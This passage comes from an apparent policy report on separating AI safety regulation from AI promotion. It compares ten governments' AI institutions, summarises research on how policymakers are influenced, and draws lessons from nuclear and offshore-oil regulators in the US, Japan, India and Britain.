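| European Union | Commission, including its AI Office | Commission proposes, AI Office enforces model duties | None by the Commission | Power to withhold or withdraw; some duties postponed |
| China | Planning, science and industry ministries | Cyberspace Administration, jointly with these ministries | State funds hold some stakes | Power to withhold or withdraw, mainly over content |
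| United States | White House and Commerce Department | White House and Commerce Department | No controlling stake | Incident reporting, plus limits on access to some models, by executive action |
| India | IT ministry | IT ministry | Equity in some start-ups | Voluntary for models; labelling and removal for content |
| UAE | Abu Dhabi's AI council and state funds | The same council; separate rules in financial free zones | Part of G42 | Voluntary nationally; risk assessment in one free zone |
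| Saudi Arabia | Data and AI authority, sovereign wealth fund | Data and AI authority | HUMAIN | Voluntary, alongside a binding data law |
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office and business department | The same departments, with existing regulators | No controlling stake | Voluntary for models; binding duties for some online services |
| Canada | Industry department and AI minister | Industry department and AI minister | No controlling stake | Voluntary |
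| South Korea | Science ministry | Science ministry | No controlling stake | Power to withhold or withdraw; fines on hold |
| Japan | Cabinet Office and industry ministry | Cabinet Office | No controlling stake | Voluntary |

In every row, promoters play a large part in making the rules, yet the duties range from voluntary principles to a power to take a system off the market. Giving promoters this role therefore doesn't by itself determine how strict a government will be. The two Gulf states, which each own much of a national champion, rely mainly on voluntary rules for AI. That fits the idea that owners go easy on their own companies, but Canada and Japan also rely on voluntary rules and have no such champion.

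The table can't show whether separating safety regulation from AI promotion would make safety obligations stricter, because none of the ten governments has put frontier AI under a safety regulator that is independent of the bodies promoting it. Governments have tried that arrangement in older industries.

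## Interviews, surveys and experiments with policymakers

Laws and organisation charts show which bodies write AI rules, but not much about who persuaded the officials inside them. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing people close to AI policy, surveying politicians and the public, and testing which messages get legislators' attention. Most of this work is American, and hardly any covers officials who must both promote and regulate AI.

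### Seventeen interviews about company influence

Canada's list of ministerial meetings showed who got access to officials. Wei and colleagues interviewed people about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI, to learn what such access achieves. Wei held 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The team found people through lists of AI policy experts, relevant employers, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and ideologies. It contacted nobody then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose models.

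Only two of the interviews were with people who had worked in government, both as congressional staff. Five were with academics and other researchers, and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of these in Europe. Most interviewees were therefore describing government from the outside.

Wei showed participants a list of ways an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

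| Channel | Interviews | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies argue that rules would cost America its AI race with China, or offer their own voluntary practices as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and supply the computing power that researchers need |
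| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Politicians defer to executives' expertise and want to be close to them |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. These experts evidently thought that companies mainly influence what policymakers believe, which fits the reply to Stigler that researchers should study the information regulators find credible. But the counts only record how many people thought a channel was important, and even a channel that everyone mentioned may not have changed any laws.

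Most interviewees feared that company influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought that new regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Interviewees also expressed some worry about enforcement. One recalled that regulators had let technology companies break old rules for up to ten years because they didn't understand what was happening online.

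Even so, most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. None suggested that companies were seeking capture through governance structures, which would include the choice of who regulates AI. If companies weren't doing this, they probably weren't the ones keeping promotion and regulation together. But the United States had no regulator for general-purpose AI in early 2024, so companies had little governance structure to influence.

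The study can't reveal much about internal capture, because Wei asked about influence from companies. Birhane and colleagues' count of capture patterns in news articles has the same limit.

Some of the channels could still lead to internal capture, because a minister who believes that safety rules will mean losing the race with China doesn't need to hear the argument again from lobbyists. Interviewees also described lobbyists in Europe appealing to national interests to get better terms for local AI companies. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Such appeals should work best on governments that already want a national champion.

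In interviews, researchers could ask officials directly whether a target for GPUs or start-ups had ever changed a draft rule. Officials will evidently criticise their own government if they are not named. Mohanty and Sahu's Indian study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) included senior officials, one of whom criticised the IT ministry's work on AI risks.

### An experiment with legislators' email

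People may misjudge what influences them, so in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) observed what legislators did rather than asking them. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, covering almost every state legislator, and invite the legislators to a webinar about AI.

Each office got one of six versions of an email at random. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control versions only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert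 Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories worked better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story.

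Legislators in both parties showed as much interest in the emails about ethics as in those about economics. This is some evidence that politicians pay attention to AI even when no one mentions growth. Legislators engaged more if their legislature had more staff and money, or if their state had not yet passed AI laws.

However, a click is weak evidence of what laws a legislator will support. It shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious enough to open a link. A legislator might read about a wrongful arrest to draft a bill or to argue against one. Each office also saw only one framing, so nobody had to choose between growth and safety, as a ministry responsible for both must. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, so legislators now hear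 far more from companies.

Policymakers' attention to ethics may also fade between reading an email and making policy. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a dissertation by one of the two researchers, analysed federal policy documents and policymakers' public statements. It found that ethical and social questions got a good deal of attention, but the treatment was partly superficial, and policymakers tended to treat these questions as part of concerns about innovation and international competition.

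An experiment outside AI came closer to measuring effects on legislation. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) gave state legislators research on pending proposals. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators on four bills each, picked at random from 16, to see whether the information changed their positions. Researchers could run a similar experiment on an AI testing duty, briefing some legislators on its cost and others on the dangers it addresses.

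### What politicians say they want

Schiff and Schiff later surveyed the same legislators they had emailed. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report that 129 offices answered, about 2% of those invited. Respondents had to choose between the view that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks fairly easy to address, and the view that its social and ethical risks are a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The second view was chosen by 73% of the legislators, as it was by 70% of the Republicans among them.

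Only 45% said they would back an actual duty, in this case a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. With so few replies, the margin of error is about nine points either way, and people who answer a survey on AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Still, the gap between 73% and 45% is a reason not to treat a politician's concern about AI as support for a particular rule.

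Jacobson and colleagues also studied how several state bills became law. In 2019 Idaho's legislators considered a bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The original bill required proof that these tools were free of bias. Some opponents denied that there was a problem, and there were doubts about whether anyone could check for bias. Legislators removed the requirement, kept a duty to let the public inspect how the tools worked, and passed the bill unanimously.

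On the obligation scale, Idaho's testing duty shrank to disclosure, much as duties have elsewhere, but Idaho had no ministry trying to build an AI industry. Ordinary bargaining can evidently weaken a duty too. One of the bill's strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, whose industry the software threatened to displace. Ball warned about this kind of alliance in arguing against a central AI regulator.

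Politicians' views can also change quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. This makes it more believable that Indian officials, for example, changed their minds about an AI law because the technology had changed.

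Across both surveys, 62% of the local officials expected AI to be good for American innovation, and 72% thought rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would be beneficial. Many probably held both views and saw no conflict between them. About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they would depend on whoever offered to explain it.

None of these politicians was running a national AI programme. There seems to be no published survey of AI ministry staff, or of regulators with a growth duty, on what they do when their objectives conflict.

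### What the public would choose

If most people would accept more risk for faster progress, a government that imposed light safety duties could say it was doing what voters wanted.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let Lundgren and Tallberg work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

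A safety aim, rather than an innovation aim, made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal (about 56% versus 44%). The other two features had roughly a quarter of that effect.

Britain, where ministers have refused to require testing, had some of the strongest public support for a strict AI law, so British policy is hard to defend as what the public asked for. However, Lundgren and Tallberg didn't tell people that Britain might lose access to new models under such a law, which was the business secretary's main argument. People might choose differently if they believed that.

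The preference was weaker in India and weakest in China. India's result is statistically significant in the unweighted sample, but falls just short when Lundgren and Tallberg weight the sample to match the population. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed an attention check. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, likewise reports that people in India and China are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain and the United States. The Indian committee that put innovation ahead of restraint may therefore have been closer to Indian public opinion than British ministers are to British public opinion.

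People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. But senior officials mostly come from this group. If the difference is real, officials may give safety less weight than the public would, even without lobbying or a promotion target.

Polls with simpler questions give more dramatic results. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a survey of 1,928 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that wants stronger AI regulation. In the survey, 89% agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them, even if this slows things down. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a US poll by the AI Policy Institute,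 an advocacy group, 1,007 likely voters made a series of choices between policies for advanced AI. They preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered.

The wording of such questions makes a big difference. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports a British poll in which 39% favoured putting national technological leadership first and 43% favoured responsible development. Both of those options sound attractive, whereas it is hard to disagree with a statement that products should be safe, and survey respondents tend to agree with what they read. Opinion may also have changed in the year or more between the two British polls.

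### Testing the institution itself

The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll came closest to measuring whether people want AI regulation separated from AI promotion. In it, 84% of people worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 89% thought independent regulation important. Respondents may have meant independence from companies, from ministers or from both. Even if they all wanted a regulator outside the ministries that promote AI, that would not show that such a regulator would impose stricter duties. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment compared governments with technology firms as rule-makers, but did not compare one part of government with another.

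An experiment could test the effect of a promotion mission more directly. Researchers could show officials the same draft testing duty and the same evidence of danger, then tell a randomly chosen half that their department must also attract a certain amount of AI investment. If that half recommended weaker duties than the other half, the result would give some support to internal capture, because no company would have taken part.

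Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives policymakers a hypothetical AI promotion target and tests how it affects the safety obligations they choose. The results would also need cautious interpretation, because missing a hypothetical target can't harm an official's career or reduce a department's budget. Real agencies that have lost a promotion role but still regulate the same industry are a more demanding test.

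## Nuclear power: separations made, delayed and reversed

Nuclear power has the longest record of governments trying to separate an industry's promoter from its safety regulator. The United States split the two jobs in 1974, and Japan did so in 2012 after the Fukushima disaster. India passed a nuclear law in December 2025 that only partly separates them. By then the United States had begun to reverse its split, partly to get more electricity for AI data centres.

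### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The NRC's *History*, an official account by the agency that later took over regulation, explains that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth.

There is good evidence that safety work suffered. In 1957, scientists working for the AEC estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC ordered an update in the mid-1960s, when companies were planning much larger reactors, and the new estimate was as high as 45,000 deaths. The AEC withheld the results until 1973.

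The AEC also let its reactor developers control safety research. Milton Shaw, who ran the division developing new reactors, held the research budget and gave priority to the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses. The regulatory staff had to ask Shaw's division for the studies they needed. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core of a model reactor. At the AEC's 1972 hearings on its cooling rules, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. The AEC took safety research away from Shaw in 1973.

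A memo from September 1972 shows how concern for the industry could enter a safety decision without any company asking. Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, had suggested that the AEC stop approving reactor containments that relied on water or ice to absorb steam in an accident. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, found the idea attractive in some ways but replied that the industry had widely accepted the design and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". This is close to a written record of internal capture, because an official responsible for safety was weighing the industry's survival. The AEC went on licensing reactors with these containments. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima had containments of this kind, although the main cause was that a tsunami cut off their power.

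### What the split changed

In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three from one party, and its own research office.

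Personnel changed much less than the organisational structure. The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC together. The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner, and Hendrie became chairman in 1977. The NRC's early decisions also resembled the AEC's. Days after opening, it ordered 23 reactors to shut so that their owners could look for cracked pipes. The AEC had ordered a similar check of 21 reactors the previous September.

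By early 1979 the NRC was more willing to embarrass the industry. It moved away from a major study of reactor risks, begun under the AEC, because of technical gaps described in *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025). In March it shut five reactors after learning of an error in the calculations of how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

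The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island published its report that October. The report quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It agreed that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety primary consideration.

It describes how the NRC could label a fault "generic" if it affected several plants, then license each plant without fixing it. In 1976 the agency's independent advisers wanted more study of unlikely accidents before the Three Mile Island reactor opened. Staff called this a generic issue and licensed the reactor two years later with the question unresolved. The NRC also did its full safety review only after a company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, which made officials reluctant to order major changes. Industry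 opposition had delayed a requirement for better instruments that might have reduced confusion in the control room during the accident.

During a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, operators turned off emergency cooling too soon. An NRC inspector spent five months trying to get colleagues to take the problem seriously, then went directly to two commissioners. They agreed that it deserved more investigation, but a week after they met, operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake.

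Some of these failures had little to do with promotion, since a regulator with no promotional role can still be badly run. Offices within the NRC didn't share what they knew, the commissioners had little involvement in licensing, and no office studied how people used control rooms. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review of the agency's first five years by GAO, Congress's auditor, called for more aggressive leadership.

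After the accident, the NRC stopped licensing new plants for about a year, made operators improve training and emergency plans, and stationed inspectors at every plant. These changes came within months or a few years of the accident, but more than four years after the split. The AEC might also have tightened its rules after a meltdown. Separation probably made it easier for the NRC to act, but it took an accident to change how its staff spent their time.

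### Whether a safety-only regulator stopped construction

Some critics think the split left regulators too focused on safety. Jack Devanney, an engineer who helped design a reactor for the company ThorCon, argues that a regulator responsible only for safety will ignore the benefits of nuclear power and the harm done by coal, and that giving it the final say guarantees stagnation. If a bureaucracy must decide how safe is safe enough, he wants it to be responsible for supplying the power too.

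*Advanced Nuclear is Good for the World*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, makes a similar argument about incentives. Congress will question a regulator about an accident at a plant it approved but never about a plant that nobody built, so the safest course for officials is to approve nothing new. The NRC also gets most of its budget from fees, including charges for reviewing applications, so longer reviews bring in more money.

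In the two-task model, this regulator earns no reward for promotion, so it may demand safeguards that cost more than they are worth.

The timing fits the critics' argument less well. In his 2025 order on the NRC, President Trump contrasted the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the very few since. But the NRC was in charge for the last four years of that period and approved some of the 133 itself. Companies were already cancelling reactors throughout those four years, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that American construction costs had been rising steeply for reactors started from 1967 onwards, when the AEC still both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

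A licence also doesn't guarantee that a reactor will be built. In 2012 the NRC approved two new reactors in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors opened years late, and the owners of the South Carolina reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

The critics are still right that strict rules have drawbacks. Nordhaus, who runs the Breakthrough Institute, told NPR that the NRC had taken an "extremely conservative" view of its duty to protect the public (NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety*). Members of both parties agreed that the NRC should work faster, and in 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which directed it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. These concerns are a good reason to change a regulator's rules or deadlines, but weaker evidence that an agency promoting nuclear power should also regulate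 its safety.

### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Devanney believes that Japan, too, was right to begin with nuclear promotion and safety regulation in the same ministry. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Devanney says that Japan built some 60 reactors under this system, in an average of less than four years each. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

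Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the inquiry concluded that the disaster was man-made and that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had helped cause it. It found that the industry had captured its regulators, who depended on TEPCO's superior knowledge and put off rules that might have interrupted the company's business.

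In 1993 a separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered what would happen if a plant lost all power for a long time. It asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why they didn't need to prepare for this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials told NISA about emergency measures for plants that lost their normal controls, but NISA didn't pass them on to the companies. The inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

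These examples mostly concern pressure from companies, but capture within government is also documented. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission wanted to bring Japan's evacuation plans closer to new international standards. NISA repeatedly asked it to stop, partly because the change could make people more anxious about nuclear power. Their correspondence, which exists because the two bodies were separate, became public in 2012.

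The safety failure at Fukushima also damaged the promotion of nuclear power. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor was shut, at least temporarily. Devanney himself warns that if a regulator gives safety too little weight, the public may reject the technology altogether. Fukushima led researchers to test statistically whether agencies with several missions perform worse.

### Refusals since 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The law that created the authority was meant to stop staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority's new safety standards applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, so owners had to pass a review before restarting a reactor.

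The authority has since made decisions that cost the industry a great deal:

- In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's identity card. The ban lasted until December 2023.
- In November 2024 it rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor, because the owner couldn't rule out an active fault beneath it. This was its first outright refusal under the new standards.
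- In January 2026 it halted its review of two reactors at Hamaoka after their owner, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it might have manipulated earthquake data.

NISA had no comparable record of keeping reactors shut, so this is some of the best evidence that separation can make a regulator tougher. But Fukushima changed the standards, public opinion and the institution at about the same time, and any regulator would have found it hard to approve reactors without close scrutiny afterwards. Courts and local governors have also delayed restarts. The authority had approved 18 reactors by summer 2025, so it isn't simply opposed to nuclear power.

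Later governments have taken back some of the authority's powers. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on how long a reactor may operate from the law that governs safety to one that METI administers. METI can now let a reactor run for more than 60 years by not counting some of the time it was shut down. The authority must still check ageing reactors regularly. Four of its five commissioners supported the plan, and the fifth, Akira Ishiwata, voted against it because no new safety finding had prompted the change.

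### What "effective separation" means

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each member country to have a regulator with adequate authority, expertise, money and staff. It also requires "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

The rule separates functions, so a country can apparently keep a promoter and a regulator under one ministry if the regulator makes its own decisions. Under the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), regulators must also be free of responsibilities or interests that could unduly influence them. A government that only places the two in separate organisations could therefore fail to meet the rule. For instance, a regulator isn't independent if the promoter decides how many inspectors it can hire.

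The Convention has no penalties. Members report on their own systems every three years and comment on each other's reports. Japan had been a member since the 1990s, and in 2007 an IAEA review team judged NISA to be effectively independent of the METI agency that promoted energy. The Fukushima accident four years later showed how much the reviewers had missed. They could examine NISA's legal position, but they could less easily see which questions its officials were reluctant to ask.

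### India's regulator and the law of 2025

India created its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983 by executive order. The board answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the Department of Atomic Energy, which ran the country's nuclear programme. This resembles the AI Safety Institute's position inside the IndiaAI Mission, except that the nuclear board could license plants and order them to stop.

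In August 2012 India's state auditor reported that the board couldn't make its own safety rules and that the largest fine for breaking safety rules was 500 rupees, then about $9. The government had asked the board for a national radiation safety policy in 1983, and almost thirty years later the board still hadn't written one. About 91% of the country's medical X-ray facilities were unregistered. The auditor cited the Japanese inquiry's findings as a warning of what could happen without an autonomous regulator.

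The X-ray finding complicates the usual explanation, because registering X-ray machines would hardly have threatened the reactor programme. A lack of staff and powers must therefore account for much of the neglect. But the board's superiors could have asked for more staff and stronger powers, which the board did not get for decades.

In 2011, India's government introduced a bill to create a more independent authority, but it lapsed in 2014. Parliament then passed the SHANTI Act in December 2025. The Act opens nuclear power to private companies, which the government hopes will help India reach 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. It also gives the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board a basis in statute and allows much larger fines. However, the Atomic Energy Commission sets up the committee that recommends the board's members, and the commission's chairman leads a council that reviews complaints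 about the board's decisions.

India has given its regulator a firmer legal position, but the promoter still influences who runs it. That influence could matter more as private nuclear power grows, because the board will have to regulate companies that the government is trying to attract.

The table compares the arrangements in the three countries.

| Regulator | Its job | Position in government | Who chooses its leaders |
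|---|---|---|---|
| US AEC, 1954–75 | Promotion and safety | Independent commission | President and Senate |
| US NRC, from 1975 | Safety | Independent commission | President and Senate, with limits on party balance |
| Japan's NISA, 2001–12 | Safety | Inside the industry ministry | Industry ministry |
| Japan's NRA, from 2012 | Safety | Attached to the environment ministry | Prime minister and parliament |
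| India's board, before the 2025 law | Safety | Under the Atomic Energy Commission | Government |
| India's board, under the 2025 law | Safety | Statutory body | Government, advised by a committee that the Atomic Energy Commission sets up |

Safety was officially the main job of both NISA and the Indian board, but neither was independent of the people promoting nuclear power.

### Washington reverses course

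In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. Until then the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted on draft rules in public. Now they vote in private, and their votes stay secret until a rule is final, according to NPR. If the NRC and the White House can't agree on a rule, the president decides. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a safety duty changed because of the NRC's own judgement or White House pressure.

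Trump went further in a second order in May, the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which named AI among the industries that nuclear power should supply and set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order added "facilitating nuclear power" to the NRC's mission and told the agency to consider economic and security benefits as well as safety. This resembles a British growth duty, but the order also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required staff cuts and a complete rewrite of the agency's rules.

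The White House also changed who had influence inside the NRC. Trump fired Democratic commissioner Chris Hanson in June 2025. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Energy Department lawyer Seth Cohen joined a committee steering the reforms, alongside an NRC general counsel who had come from the same department. Three officials told Camacho that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. The department also dropped its own rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to encourage the NRC to do the same.

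David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that Cohen had expected the agency to more or less "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already approved. Wright said he had objected. But another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review designs together.

These changes had causes besides AI, since the February order covered independent agencies in general and Congress had already asked the NRC to work faster. But Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety standards, and Camacho notes that prominent technology investors had campaigned against the NRC's slow approvals. If that pressure helped produce the orders, a mission to promote AI has weakened the independence of a regulator whose work doesn't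 involve AI models.

### Results by late 2026

The NRC has approved some projects quickly. By June 2026 it had cleared an advanced fuel facility and given a construction permit to TerraPower, a reactor company backed by Bill Gates. But TerraPower had applied in March 2024, more than a year before the May order, and Judi Greenwald, who heads the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, told Camacho that the NRC had already been getting faster. Ho Nieh, the agency's new chairman, insisted that "independence does not mean isolation" and that its safety mission was intact (Acharya, 2026).

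Other reactors avoided the NRC because the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, authorised them itself. Four small reactors in its pilot programme reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by the target date of 4 July (World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026)). A fifth followed in August (Patel's *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026)). The Department of Energy (2026) described the fourth as a "zero-power" demonstration, so at least one of these milestones was modest. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported that officials had rewritten a set of safety directives and shown them to the companies they covered, but not to the public.

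The NRC's own rules changed more slowly. In October it finished the first major change to its reactor rules under the May order, letting companies use Energy Department and military test results in applications for commercial licences. Companies must still show that their reactors meet NRC requirements and explain any differences from the tested reactor (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Later that month the agency set a target of about a year for settling most contested licensing hearings. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had set aside advice from its independent advisory committee. In November it narrowed that committee's reviews to new designs and other significant safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

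The May order called for all the final rules by 23 November 2026, but the NRC proposed its broad overhaul of licensing and oversight only in September, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. White House control has caused delay. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) puts the average White House review at 70 days. Review took 211 days for a draft rule that the industry wanted for fusion machines, and 11 days for the draft on reactors that other departments had already approved.

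Even under this much pressure, the NRC has kept at least one safety requirement. In January 2026 it dropped a plan to end its rules on whether reactors could withstand an aircraft crash, according to Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026). The reasons for the reversal aren't clear.

The loss of staff may matter more than any single rule, because with fewer experts the NRC will find it harder both to approve reactors quickly and to notice what is wrong with them. The agency lost a net total of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026. Most left through voluntary retirement, and GAO's *Nuclear Power* also cites competition from industry. Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used only one of them, awarding performance bonuses to 18 people. FedScoop reported that the White House's budget for 2027 proposed cutting another 196 jobs and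 almost a quarter of the funding for the agency's inspector general.

There is no good measure yet of whether American reactors have become less safe, because serious accidents are rare. In September Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, asked it for data on radiation doses, inspections and enforcement from before the changes, so that Congress could compare later results with them. In the same letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked what results would persuade the NRC to restore a safety requirement it had removed.

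## Offshore oil and aviation: what changed when promotion was removed

Accidents on oil platforms and aircraft used to be more common than nuclear ones, so there are more results to compare. In both industries, governments have also cut back a regulator's promotional role after a disaster. Britain moved offshore safety to a different department in 1991, and the United States began splitting up its offshore agency in 2010. In American aviation, Congress changed only the wording of the regulator's duties.

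### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started up equipment without knowing that maintenance on it was unfinished. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

A single division of the Department of Energy both licensed oil production and regulated safety on the platforms. A government committee reviewed this arrangement in 1980 and kept it (Paterson 2011, *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*). Two members dissented, warning of the "possibility of shared values" between the regulator and the industry.

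The department also had too few staff to investigate every serious accident. Frank Dobson, the opposition's energy spokesman, said it had six full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use".

Dobson also looked up what energy secretaries had listed as their department's main achievements between 1983 and 1985. In 2,405 words, they never mentioned safety. Dobson was an opposition politician and chose this example himself, but it fits the multitask model's prediction that safety work earns officials little credit.

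In November 1990 Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The two most important were to move offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated factories and chemical plants, and to require a "safety case" for every platform. In a safety case, the operator identifies what could cause a major accident, assesses the risks, and shows that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that workers would have a temporary refuge and a way to escape. HSE's specialists examine the document, and the operator can't run the platform until they accept it, so this counts as a power to withhold on the obligation scale.

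Piper Alpha may not prove that a promoter shouldn't regulate safety, though many people cite it as proof. Scott and Bunn (2018), for instance, say in *Piper Alpha* that the energy department was unsuitable to run the new system because of its other responsibilities. But John Wakeham, then energy secretary, told Parliament that Cullen had not based his recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety (Hansard, 1990). Wakeham was defending his own department, but Cullen did recommend moving offshore safety regulation to HSE only "on balance", and many of his criticisms concerned expertise. He thought the department had cut offshore regulation off from modern safety practice on land, which HSE knew well.

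### What the North Sea figures can show

Official figures for the British oil and gas industry, published in Hansard (1999), cover the years before and after the move. The averages below leave out the deaths on Piper Alpha and stop in 1996, when the reporting rules changed.

| Years | Safety regulator | Safety cases | Deaths and major injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 to 1990–91 | Department of Energy | No | 87 |
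| 1991–92 to 1992–93 | HSE | Not yet in force | 94 |
| 1993–94 to 1995–96 | HSE | Phased in | 51 |

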